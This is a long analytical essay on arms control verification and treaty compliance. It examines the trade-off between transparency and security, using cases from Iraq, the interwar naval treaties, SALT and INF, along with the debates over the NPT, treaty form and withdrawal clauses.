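The most useful cases would be deals that failed over who would gain more, even though cheating was easy to detect and compensation could have been immediate. Several of these would support the realist view that relative gains are a separate obstacle. If deals under these conditions nearly always succeed after some haggling, Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi are probably right that the real difficulty is trusting a rival to provide compensation later.

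Japan's departure from the naval treaties comes close to the first kind of case, since battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, and Japan openly objected to the ratio. But it had lived with that ratio for more than a decade. By contrast, the two sides signed SALT I despite its unequal ceilings, and satellites could count the launchers.

A list of failed negotiations would leave out the talks that, according to Fearon, never started because states feared cheating. Researchers would also need documents written before the talks that show how large a gap each side thought it could tolerate. Japan's naval planners had settled on 70 percent of American strength well before the Washington conference, but their government still signed a treaty that set the figure at 60 percent.

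## Can compliance be checked without giving away secrets?

Institutionalists treat monitoring as the answer to cheating. Coe and Vaynman agree that it can work, but they then have to explain why states seldom let inspectors in. Inspections allow a government to prove to its rival that it isn't arming, and they cost very little compared with an arms race.

Their explanation is that giving inspectors access to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help the other side in a conflict. A team that checks a base for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the *transparency–security trade-off*. American officials recognized it early. A 1951 CIA study of how the superpowers might count and inspect each other's forces concluded that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room to hide things but would also expose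 more American secrets.

### A deal without inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm and state A monitors it. If B succeeds in arming, A has to give it better terms in their disputes from then on. To prevent this, A can build up its own forces, impose sanctions or attack, all of which are costly. Both could avoid these costs through a deal in which A rewards B for not arming.

In a *closed* deal, A relies on its own intelligence, such as spies, intercepted messages and satellite photographs. In an *open* deal, B also admits inspectors or hands over information.

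B will keep a closed deal if the reward it risks losing is at least as large as what it can expect to gain by cheating:

δ[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ δpG − c

Here p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and q is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the two sides together save by having a deal, which is the most A can offer B as a reward. G is what being armed is worth to B, compared with being caught and punished. The cost of trying to arm is c, and δ is the discount factor. The left side also includes p because B loses the reward even if it succeeds, since A then learns of the new weapons.

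Suppose δ is 0.95, p is 0.1, c is 0.2 and S is 2. If being armed is worth 10 to B, the right side is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.2, or 0.75. The left side is 0.19 + 1.71q, so A needs a detection chance, q, of about 0.33 per period. The table also shows what happens if B can arm twice as fast.

| Value to B of being armed (G) | Detection chance needed if p = 0.1 | Detection chance needed if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
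| 5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.61 | Even certain detection is not enough |

Monitoring can therefore work without being very good. With a detection chance of 0.33 and a p of 0.1, a state that kept trying to arm would have about a one in four chance of finishing before being caught. The deal holds because those odds are too poor to justify risking the reward.

In the bottom right cell, B is too likely to finish before A can respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that periods are short enough for A to react before B gets far. They need this assumption to prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however tempted B was to cheat.

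The formula also explains why some limits need less monitoring than others. A cap of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads would give B a smaller advantage under the cap. Limits on warships need less monitoring than limits on cyber weapons, which may look like ordinary software.

### When inspectors see too much

If A's intelligence isn't good enough to verify a closed deal, B has to open up to inspectors. But A might use what it learns to attack B or to arm more effectively, and B could expel the inspectors and start arming. An open deal works only if it is valuable enough to keep both sides from doing these things, which limits how open B can safely be.

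The following numbers are invented, but they use the same δ, c and p of 0.1. Everything A and B are disputing is worth 1 per period, or 20 in total. If they fought while B was closed to inspectors, A would get 15 and B would get 3, with the other 2 lost. B would get 13 if it managed to arm, so G is 10. Let W be what A would get from a conflict while B was open to inspection. An open deal then requires

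1 + 0.95W − 0.2 + 0.95(0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 3) ≤ 20

The 1 is the value of the current period. The rest is what A could get by exploiting B's openness, plus what B could get by closing up and trying to arm. If these add up to more than 20, no division of the benefits can satisfy both states. W can therefore be at most about 16.2, so inspections can improve A's prospects in a conflict by only about 1.2.

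Suppose A's intelligence gives it a 0.1 chance of detecting a violation, and inspections can raise this chance. B loses whatever A gains in a conflict from the extra information.

| Added to A's value from conflict by each extra 0.1 chance of detection | Lowest detection chance that deters B | Highest that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.70 | Yes |
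| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.30 | No |

The floor rises because A needs a larger share to stay in the deal, which leaves less to reward B. In the last row, inspections thorough enough to satisfy A would reveal too much for B to accept, so the deal fails even though both states would be better off with it.

A state may therefore refuse inspectors even if it has no banned weapons. The risk of admitting them depends on what else they would see. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs is harder to check because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors might need access to many military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran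 had reportedly tested high explosives.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition for lifting sanctions on Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association, the burden of proof fell explicitly on Iraq. Iraq had ended its weapons programs by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003, believing that they continued.

Coe and Vaynman argue that a closed deal was impossible because American intelligence had missed too much. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. An open deal would have endangered Saddam. The Special Security Office, which hid Iraq's weapons work, also protected him, and his palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons program, were also where he lived. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to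 coordinate with Iraqis plotting a coup.

Iraq's obstruction supports this account. Nearly all the visits that Iraq blocked or delayed involved the palaces, the Special Security Office or similar sites. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Washington could hardly promise not to exploit what inspectors found, since the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998 had made regime change official policy, as RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1* notes. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

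But Iraq had other reasons to behave as it did. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that earlier cheating had trapped Iraqi leaders, because continued denial kept the sanctions in place and further admissions also made lifting them unlikely. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. They still acted as if they had something to hide after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a seminar on the same research.

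Iraq also lacked the evidence to clear itself. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* reports that Saddam had the weapons destroyed in 1991 without keeping records that could have proved it. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) adds that Saddam saw little risk in obstruction, expecting at worst continued sanctions and very limited strikes.

Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, established the truth at modest cost. But the group worked in a country the United States had just conquered, so its experience is a poor guide to what an independent government might have allowed.

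The claim also assumes that Washington went to war mainly over the weapons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes a "hegemony school" of scholars who think the war's main purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. The trade-off explains Iraq's obstruction much better than it explains the war, since better inspections might not have prevented the invasion if these scholars are right.

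### Ships, soldiers and aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but failed to limit their armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to monitoring. Battleships were slow to build and hard to hide, so the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. A rival might slightly exceed the tonnage limit unnoticed, but a large excess would be obvious.

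Armies and air forces were harder to check from outside. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that built commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this, since Allied teams had done similar work in Germany after the First World War, and Britain and France thought those teams had done it well.

Britain nevertheless refused inspections at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France, and the government feared that France would stop believing the promise if it learned how low the stocks were. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn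 too much about its defenses in the Philippines.

The British case fits the trade-off only loosely, because the immediate worry was what a friendly country would learn. Inspectors also could not have resolved the disagreement between France and Germany. France wanted to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, and no German government could easily accept that forever. The talks might therefore have failed even if Britain had had nothing to hide.

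Coe and Vaynman also consider whether states simply preferred to ban offensive weapons. They find little sign of this in the records of the talks. Each government tended to argue that the weapons it relied on were defensive, and the delegates never agreed on which ones were offensive.

### Counting missiles from space

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defenses at their existing levels, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. The Soviets rejected the inspections. American officials were privately uneasy about them too, because Soviet inspectors might learn how American warheads were designed. But the Americans also thought the freeze could not be verified without inspections, so they could not accept any version of it.

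Eight years later the two sides signed SALT I, which had no inspections and relied on "national technical means", mainly satellites, to check compliance. Satellites could see missile silos and submarines more reliably than they could see the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. Coe and Vaynman conclude that better satellites had made the agreement possible.

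One of the same researchers later co-wrote *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), which argues instead that the rockets had changed more than the satellites had. In 1962, American intelligence could locate the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviet space program and the military used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the Soviets kept many of their nuclear missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still stood on well-known launch pads. American analysts could therefore tell them apart in a 1971 estimate, and Vaynman and Volpe think better satellites had little to do with it.

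The two explanations are compatible, because a satellite has to find a launcher and its users have to know what the launcher is for. But in a footnote, Coe and Vaynman mention another reason for the Soviet refusal. The Soviet Union had far fewer weapons in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. By 1972 it had caught up. Monitoring, rocket design and the balance of forces all changed between 1964 and 1972, so these two cases can't show which change mattered most.

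Verification by satellite also depended on secrecy. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) explains that it worked better if the Soviets did not know when American satellites were overhead or what they could see. In 1979, U.S. officials feared that the Soviets had obtained secret details of the satellites and could use them to hide violations of SALT II. Members of Congress questioned whether national technical means were still enough to verify the treaty.

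### Inspectors at the factory gate

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and traveled on mobile launchers, which could move at night to avoid satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere" at any site connected with missiles. The talks failed. The Soviets believed that inspectors would study weapons the treaty did not cover.

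The Americans eventually became nervous about their own proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that worked on stealth aircraft and advanced radar. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because the Soviets could have demanded to inspect a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

A harder problem was that the Soviets built the banned SS-20 missile in the same factory as the SS-25, which they were allowed to keep. The two missiles had identical first stages, and inspectors who opened every canister would have learned a great deal about the SS-25. American engineers designed an X-ray system for the factory exit that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, and revealed little else. Each side agreed to let the other monitor the exits of one missile factory.

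The treaty also allowed each side to inspect declared sites at the start, watch the destruction of missiles, confirm that sites had closed, and make some visits at short notice. After a set period, the inspections were due to end and each side would rely on its own intelligence. Even the X-ray system caused disputes, and the Soviets later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed.

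This is the best case for the trade-off, because officials on both sides discussed it openly and better technology clearly reduced it. But the Soviet change of mind owed a lot to politics. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him. They had concluded that the military was mainly protecting itself from embarrassment, and inspections would also let Gorbachev see what his own generals were doing.

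Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that earlier Soviet leaders had feared that openness to Western audiences would make Soviet citizens doubt the system. Gorbachev's government worried less about this. Its weapons factories still contained secrets, but it had decided that fewer of them were worth protecting if that meant continuing the arms race. By April 1987, Gorbachev was proposing highly intrusive inspections, and one Soviet plan went further than the Americans wanted. Some of these offers may have been bluffs, but Soviet planning papers suggest that the interest was at least partly genuine.

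### How much does the trade-off explain?

Using inflation-adjusted data on national military spending, Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of all the world's arming over the past two centuries. They have therefore tested the theory on some of the most expensive rivalries in modern history.

The 40 percent figure covers the spending in these arms races, including money that the states would have spent even with a treaty, so it does not show that the trade-off caused 40 percent of the world's arming. After SALT I, for instance, both superpowers still had well over a thousand missile launchers. We also cannot tell from three settings how often the trade-off prevented agreements in the other 60 percent. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off is probably responsible for a substantial portion of failures.

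Many scholars blame domestic politics instead. American hawks often demanded stricter verification than doves did, and treaties failed or stalled over the disagreement. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspections were harmless, both governments could have accepted whatever the most suspicious group demanded. The hawks' demands were an obstacle because the other side had good reason to refuse them.

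The reply works only if the hawks would have accepted a deal once the other side agreed to their terms. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted the moral high ground. In such cases, a dispute about inspectors may hide that one side didn't want a deal. Fearon's account of the 1950s, in which Washington was holding out for better terms, raises a similar doubt.

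Other scholars emphasize the pursuit of superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants to be ahead should prefer a treaty that preserves its lead, because it is cheaper. That is true, but the weaker state has to agree to stay behind. If it expects to catch up, as the Soviets did in 1964, there may be no ratio of arms that both sides will accept.

The most persuasive evidence for the trade-off between verification and secrecy comes from governments that turned down inspections they had strong reasons to want. In the early 1990s, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had violated a treaty by running an enormous biological weapons program, and it wasn't sure that Russia had ended all of it. It still opposed adding routine inspections to the treaty, mainly to protect its own biodefense program. By contrast, the Soviet Union agreed in 1959 to on-site inspections in Antarctica,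 where it had few military secrets to lose. Both decisions seem to have depended on what inspectors might learn rather than on a fixed attitude toward inspections.

### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, but this complicates control much more for some weapons than for others. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily observers can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. A state needs closer monitoring to catch cheating when the two versions look alike, and that monitoring reveals more information unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

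| | Few military and civilian uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections reveal too much, but states may not need them: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need close inspections, but can accept them: nuclear technology | States need close inspections and can't accept them: cyber weapons, drones |

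Nuclear technology shows why a weapon can be hard to identify but still possible to control. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 depends on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. These inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft because nuclear plants usually stand apart from other industries and military bases. When West German officials objected in 1967 that the Soviets might use the inspections to spy, they were worried about the nuclear industry's secrets, not the country's other defenses.

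Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right box the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons moved into it during the 1970s, as spacecraft became more capable and armies and businesses came to depend on them. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Repeated talks produced no agreement. In those that began in 1978, the Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

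Their study covers 24 technologies and counts some more than once because they changed over time, for a total of 29 cases. Five are in the dead zone, and the only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. The results fit the theory well, but the evidence is unevenly spread. Sixteen cases fall in the box with warships and only two in the one where cooperation should be easiest. The researchers also had to judge how distinguishable each technology was, which is hard to do without being influenced by whether states reached an agreement.

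### Why better sensors may not help

Better technology can let states check compliance without giving away secrets, as it did at the Soviet missile factory. Vaynman argues that whether it helps depends on three things: whether a sensor works from outside the country, whether its owner can prove what it records, and whether new technology makes cheating easier to hide.

Satellites usually help, because states already watch each other with them and don't need permission to do so. An agreement that relies on them therefore reveals little new. With cheap commercial satellites, a government that accuses its rival of cheating can also publish pictures without exposing its own spy satellites.

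A sensor inside the other country raises a different problem, because the host has to know what the sensor can't detect. Vaynman compares a human inspector with a mounted camera. The host can decide where and when an inspector goes, but can't stop the inspector from turning around or remembering what was there. With a camera, the host can fix the direction and resolution. A drone could be worse for the host than either, since it can change course quickly and its owner may not want to explain how it works.

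Artificial intelligence makes it harder to know which information is harmless. A state may be willing to reveal a few routine details, but it can't be sure what its rival could learn by using AI to combine them with other data. The rival could reassure it only by revealing how the software works, which may also be a military secret. Vaynman therefore expects AI to help with monitoring from outside but to make states warier of inspections.

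Technology can also hide cheating. A state that has destroyed its old weapons might be able to rebuild them with 3D printers, without the large factories that once revealed such work. Inspectors would need more access for longer. But printers keep digital records of what they make, and a state could share those records to show that it isn't making banned parts.

States can limit what inspections reveal by using a neutral organization that reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides have to believe that it will report violations and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might doubt this. Rivals can also build the monitoring equipment together so that each knows what the equipment can do, and the superpowers cooperated on verification technology even when relations were tense. Where neither approach is possible, Vaynman thinks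 states may keep using cameras and human inspectors, because everyone understands how much those can see.

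## Does treaty law restrain states, or record what they would do anyway?

Even perfect monitoring can only reveal that a rival has broken a treaty. No court can make the rival dismantle its missiles, and sanctions are costly and slow to organize. Yet states seem to keep most of their treaties most of the time. Many international lawyers conclude that legal commitments influence governments even without punishment. Skeptics suspect that governments mainly promise to do what they would have done anyway.

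### Why governments might comply without punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, concede that nobody can measure how well states comply overall. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but left Turkey and Jordan alone, and there is no obvious way to weigh the borders it respected against those it violated. Their working assumption is that states generally tend to comply, partly because most officials who deal with treaties already assume the same.

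The assumption is plausible because governments have limited time. A ministry that reconsidered every commitment each year would do little else, so ministries follow existing rules unless something important has changed. An official who wants to break a treaty has to persuade colleagues who have already planned around it. The terms should also suit the states that signed them, since international law can't bind a state without its consent and negotiations often last for years.

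Officials also react differently to a weapon that violates a treaty than to one that doesn't. Without the ABM Treaty, a Soviet missile defense system would have been a military problem, and the United States would probably have responded with its own system or another military step. If the Soviets had built the same system in violation of the treaty, Chayes and Chayes expect the reaction would have been hostile across the board and would have endangered cooperation on other matters for years.

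They attribute most lapses to vague wording, to governments that lack the means to carry out their promises, and to the time that new rules take to work. The ABM Treaty, for example, required certain radars to stand on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviets built some as far as 400 kilometers from the border, and the United States didn't react. The Soviets then built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. The United States also tested limits by putting opaque shelters over missile silos during construction work, although SALT I prohibited deliberate concealment from satellites.

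Law can shape a weapons program even when a government is looking for ways around the law. The Reagan administration wanted missile defenses in space, but Congress insisted that tests conform to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each test against detailed rules, and it approved devices that were too weak or otherwise unsuitable to work as real components. But the rules were classified, so the Soviets could not check them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted similar Soviet tests as lawful.

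If states violate treaties mostly because they misunderstand the rules or lack the means to comply, the remedy is to clarify the rules, share information and help struggling states. Political scientists call this the *managerial* view. It fits the early 1990s well, when several successor states to the Soviet Union inherited obligations to destroy nuclear weapons and some lacked the money or expertise to do so.

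Misunderstanding and lack of capacity do not explain all Soviet treaty violations. Chayes and Chayes thought that, apart from the Krasnoyarsk radar, the arms control violations the United States regularly accused the Soviet Union of were open to dispute. But Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program ever since it signed the treaty banning such weapons.

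### Easy music and easy treaties

A skeptical school board member wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not. Orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that her district's orchestras have switched to easier music.

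Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) criticize the managerial view in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* States choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating terms that they expect someone to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties ask for little. The important measure is the *depth of cooperation*, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

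Suppose two states agree to cut their arsenals by x percent. The treaty is worth 2x a year to each, and a state that cheats for one year gains an extra x². Doubling the cut then doubles the benefit but quadruples the temptation, since hidden weapons matter more when the rival has fewer of its own. The other state responds by suspending the treaty for n years, which costs the cheat 2x in each of them. If δ is 0.9, cheating doesn't pay as long as

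2x(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ) ≥ x²

| Size of the cut (x) | Yearly benefit if both comply | Extra gain from cheating for a year | Years of suspension needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 percent | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| 10 percent | 20 | 100 | 8 |
| 16 percent | 32 | 256 | 21 |
| 20 percent | 40 | 400 | Even a permanent suspension is not enough |

These payoffs are invented, but Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of trade. In their model, two countries would each charge 100 percent tariffs without a treaty, and δ is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each violation leads to two periods of punishment. Even endless punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs, but deeper treaties need stronger punishment whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits.

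Cold War arms control offers some support for the view that treaties record what states would do anyway. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the level the two sides already had or were building. SALT II would have let the two sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent by 1985. Both governments could follow such rules and still carry out much of what they had already planned.

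Later treaties went deeper. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent, yet neither contained provisions for punishing a violator. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet political system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. That is more convincing for START than for the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Their theory also becomes impossible to disprove if every deep treaty is taken as evidence that the parties no longer wanted the weapons.

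The Washington Naval Treaty required a lot of its members, and they cheated. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each about 20 percent larger than announced. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were each close to 36,000 tons, though the limit was 33,000. The US Navy could cite a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, so the managerial view can explain the carriers, but not the cruisers, whose builders concealed about a sixth of each ship's size. Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed.

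American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to the ones they knew about or suspected. More inspections would have helped only if the United States had been willing to act on the results. Still, the treaty's main limits on battleships lasted for more than a decade. Chayes and Chayes would call this an acceptable level of compliance, meaning one that still protects the interests that led states to make the treaty.

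The two camps also disagree about why the oil-tanker equipment rules that Ronald Mitchell studied worked so well. Managerialists credit easy inspection, but Downs and colleagues point out that port officials could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of some $20,000 a day. Similarly, as governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they made it much easier for members of the new World Trade Organization to retaliate against violators.

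Downs and colleagues are right that good compliance with modest treaties is little evidence of how states would treat demanding ones. They think new technology, changes in prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but they stress enforcement because policymakers know more about how to use it.

### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduce proliferation?

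Comparing members of a treaty with non-members can make a useless treaty look effective. Suppose 80 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 want them. Seventy-five of the uninterested states join a ban, and so do five of the interested ones. The ban changes no state's behavior, and eight of the 20 interested states start weapons programs, two of them members and six non-members. That is 2.5 percent of the 80 members and 30 percent of the 20 non-members. An observer who knew only these figures might conclude that the ban reduced weapons programs by more than 90 percent.

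This is the *selection problem*, and there is evidence that it affects nuclear treaties. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states eligible to join regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. States were less likely to ratify if they had reasons or resources to build a bomb, such as military conflicts or nuclear-related materials. But states that expected future conflict with the nuclear powers were more likely to ratify, so members are not simply the states with the fewest security worries.

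Governments also join for reasons unrelated to whether they want nuclear weapons. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* groups the explanations into national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits available only to members, and domestic politics. A state that joined under pressure may be giving up something it wanted, so the treaty has a real chance of restraining it.

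The ideal test of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would assign membership at random, which is impossible. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to approximate it in a 2016 study. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its observable characteristics, then matched members in a particular year with very similar non-members and compared their behavior. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the estimated chance of a state pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, or about 83 percent lower for members.

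Of thirteen earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among treaty members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few states have built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programs began and ended, so recoding a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

Matching also can't account for intentions that governments hide. Two states may have the same rivals, wealth and nuclear industry, while only one has leaders who secretly want a bomb. CSIS notes that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The study is good evidence that the treaty reduces proliferation, but weaker evidence that the reduction is as large as 83 percent.

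Even an exact estimate would not isolate the effect of law, because members of the NPT also accept inspectors, gain access to civilian nuclear technology and may face sanctions if they cheat. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. Inspections and the fear of punishment may explain much of that record.

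The legal commitment probably matters most when a government changes its mind. Suppose one set of leaders joins the NPT sincerely and their successors want a bomb. The new leaders can leave, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans and might provoke sanctions or an attack. The treaty then restrains the new leaders, even though it only recorded the intentions of those who signed it.

### Does a more formal agreement last longer?

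States can also restrain themselves without a binding treaty. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that law can be harder or softer, depending on how binding and precise the rules are and whether an outside body interprets them. Harder law makes a promise more credible, but it takes longer to negotiate and leaves states less freedom to adapt. Softer law suits governments that need to act quickly or don't know what they will want in ten years.

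In 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about the security of Soviet warheads, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were not legally binding and included no verification. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of how long arms control agreements last, finds that the two countries followed them for decades, although the State Department later judged Russia's forces inconsistent with its promises. A treaty might have lasted longer, but neither president thought there was time to negotiate one.

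American practice allows legal forms to be compared on a larger scale. The president can submit an agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote, or make a congressional-executive agreement, which needs only simple majorities in both houses. Congress often authorizes the second kind in advance. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, finds that treaties last longer than executive agreements, although some legal scholars argue that executive agreements are more reliable because a president can abandon a treaty more easily.

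Nyarko used 7,966 agreements signed between 1982 and 2012, of which only 5 percent were treaties. The year an agreement disappears from the State Department's annual list of agreements in force shows roughly when it ended. About 20 percent had ended by the close of the study. The rest were still in force, and an average of completed lifetimes would leave them out. Nyarko therefore used *survival analysis*, a method from medical research that estimates the risk of ending in each year for agreements that have lasted until then.

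A typical agreement had an estimated 15 percent chance of ending during the study if it was a treaty and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. Treaties still lasted longer when Nyarko accounted for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. The result also held in a demanding test meant to exclude agreements that presidents had made on their own authority. Nyarko couldn't identify these, so he assumed they were the shortest-lived executive agreements and removed up to a tenth of the sample.

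But international law treats both forms as equally binding, so a stronger obligation toward the partner can't explain why treaties last longer. Nyarko prefers a signaling explanation. Winning two-thirds of the Senate is hard, so a president who makes the effort probably means to keep the agreement. *The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 study, describes how presidents may have to cut deals with other political leaders to win approval. On this account, the Senate vote reveals a commitment that already existed. That still helps the partner, who could not otherwise tell a serious president from an insincere one.

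The evidence for signaling is thin. If signaling explains why treaties last longer than executive agreements, their advantage should be largest when a president has little support in the Senate. Nyarko estimates that a treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27 percent of an executive agreement's when support was low and 31 percent when it was high. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and he calls this test preliminary. Another possible explanation is that a two-thirds vote nearly always needs support from both parties, so the next president is less likely to object to the agreement.

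Applying the result to arms control is risky. The sample covers subjects from taxes to stolen cars, and only 1 percent of its defense agreements were treaties. Nyarko's "typical" agreement is a defense agreement with Mexico, and the estimate for it assumes the treaty form has the same proportional effect in every field. How long an agreement lasts is also different from how well it works. START left the list because it expired on schedule, while an agreement that both sides ignore could stay on it for years.

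### The right to leave

Arms control treaties usually include a way out. Some have an end date, as SALT I's five-year agreement on offensive missiles did. Others, including the INF Treaty, have no fixed end but let a party withdraw. An *escape clause* is more limited and lets a state suspend some obligations while remaining a member. Nyarko reports that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of a random sample of agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, and escape clauses in 19 percent.

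Many arms treaties have nearly the same withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing state judges this for itself and can interpret the phrase broadly. In connection with New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Russia declared that a build-up of American missile defenses could count as an extraordinary event. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton replied that such statements did not change anyone's legal obligations.

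Notice periods make departure less dangerous for the states that remain. The NPT requires three months' notice and the INF Treaty required six. Suppose a departing state could deploy new missiles four months after it stopped complying, while its rival would need nine months to respond. Six months' notice would cover the five-month gap if the departing state kept to the limits until the notice period ended, but three months' notice would not.

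Review clauses let members update a treaty so that fewer of them want to leave. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention meet about every five years to consider new science, among other things. The outcomes are often not legally binding, and many governments don't submit the reports they have agreed to send. Only 35 sent one in 2003, and the record, set in 2022, was 98 of 185 members.

An exit right makes a commitment easier to undo, but many states would never commit without one. *The Irreversibility Paradox* compares this to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. With exit rights, the trade-off is that permanence would reassure a rival but stop a state from protecting itself if conditions change.

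Suppose a treaty is worth 3 to state A if conditions stay the same and −10 if a new threat appears, and the chance of a new threat is 30 percent. If A can never leave, the treaty is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9, and A refuses to sign. If A can withdraw and get 0 when the threat appears, the treaty is worth 2.1. But state B can leave too. If B's departure would reduce the treaty's value to A by 6 on average, A should sign only if it thinks the chance of B leaving is below 35 percent.

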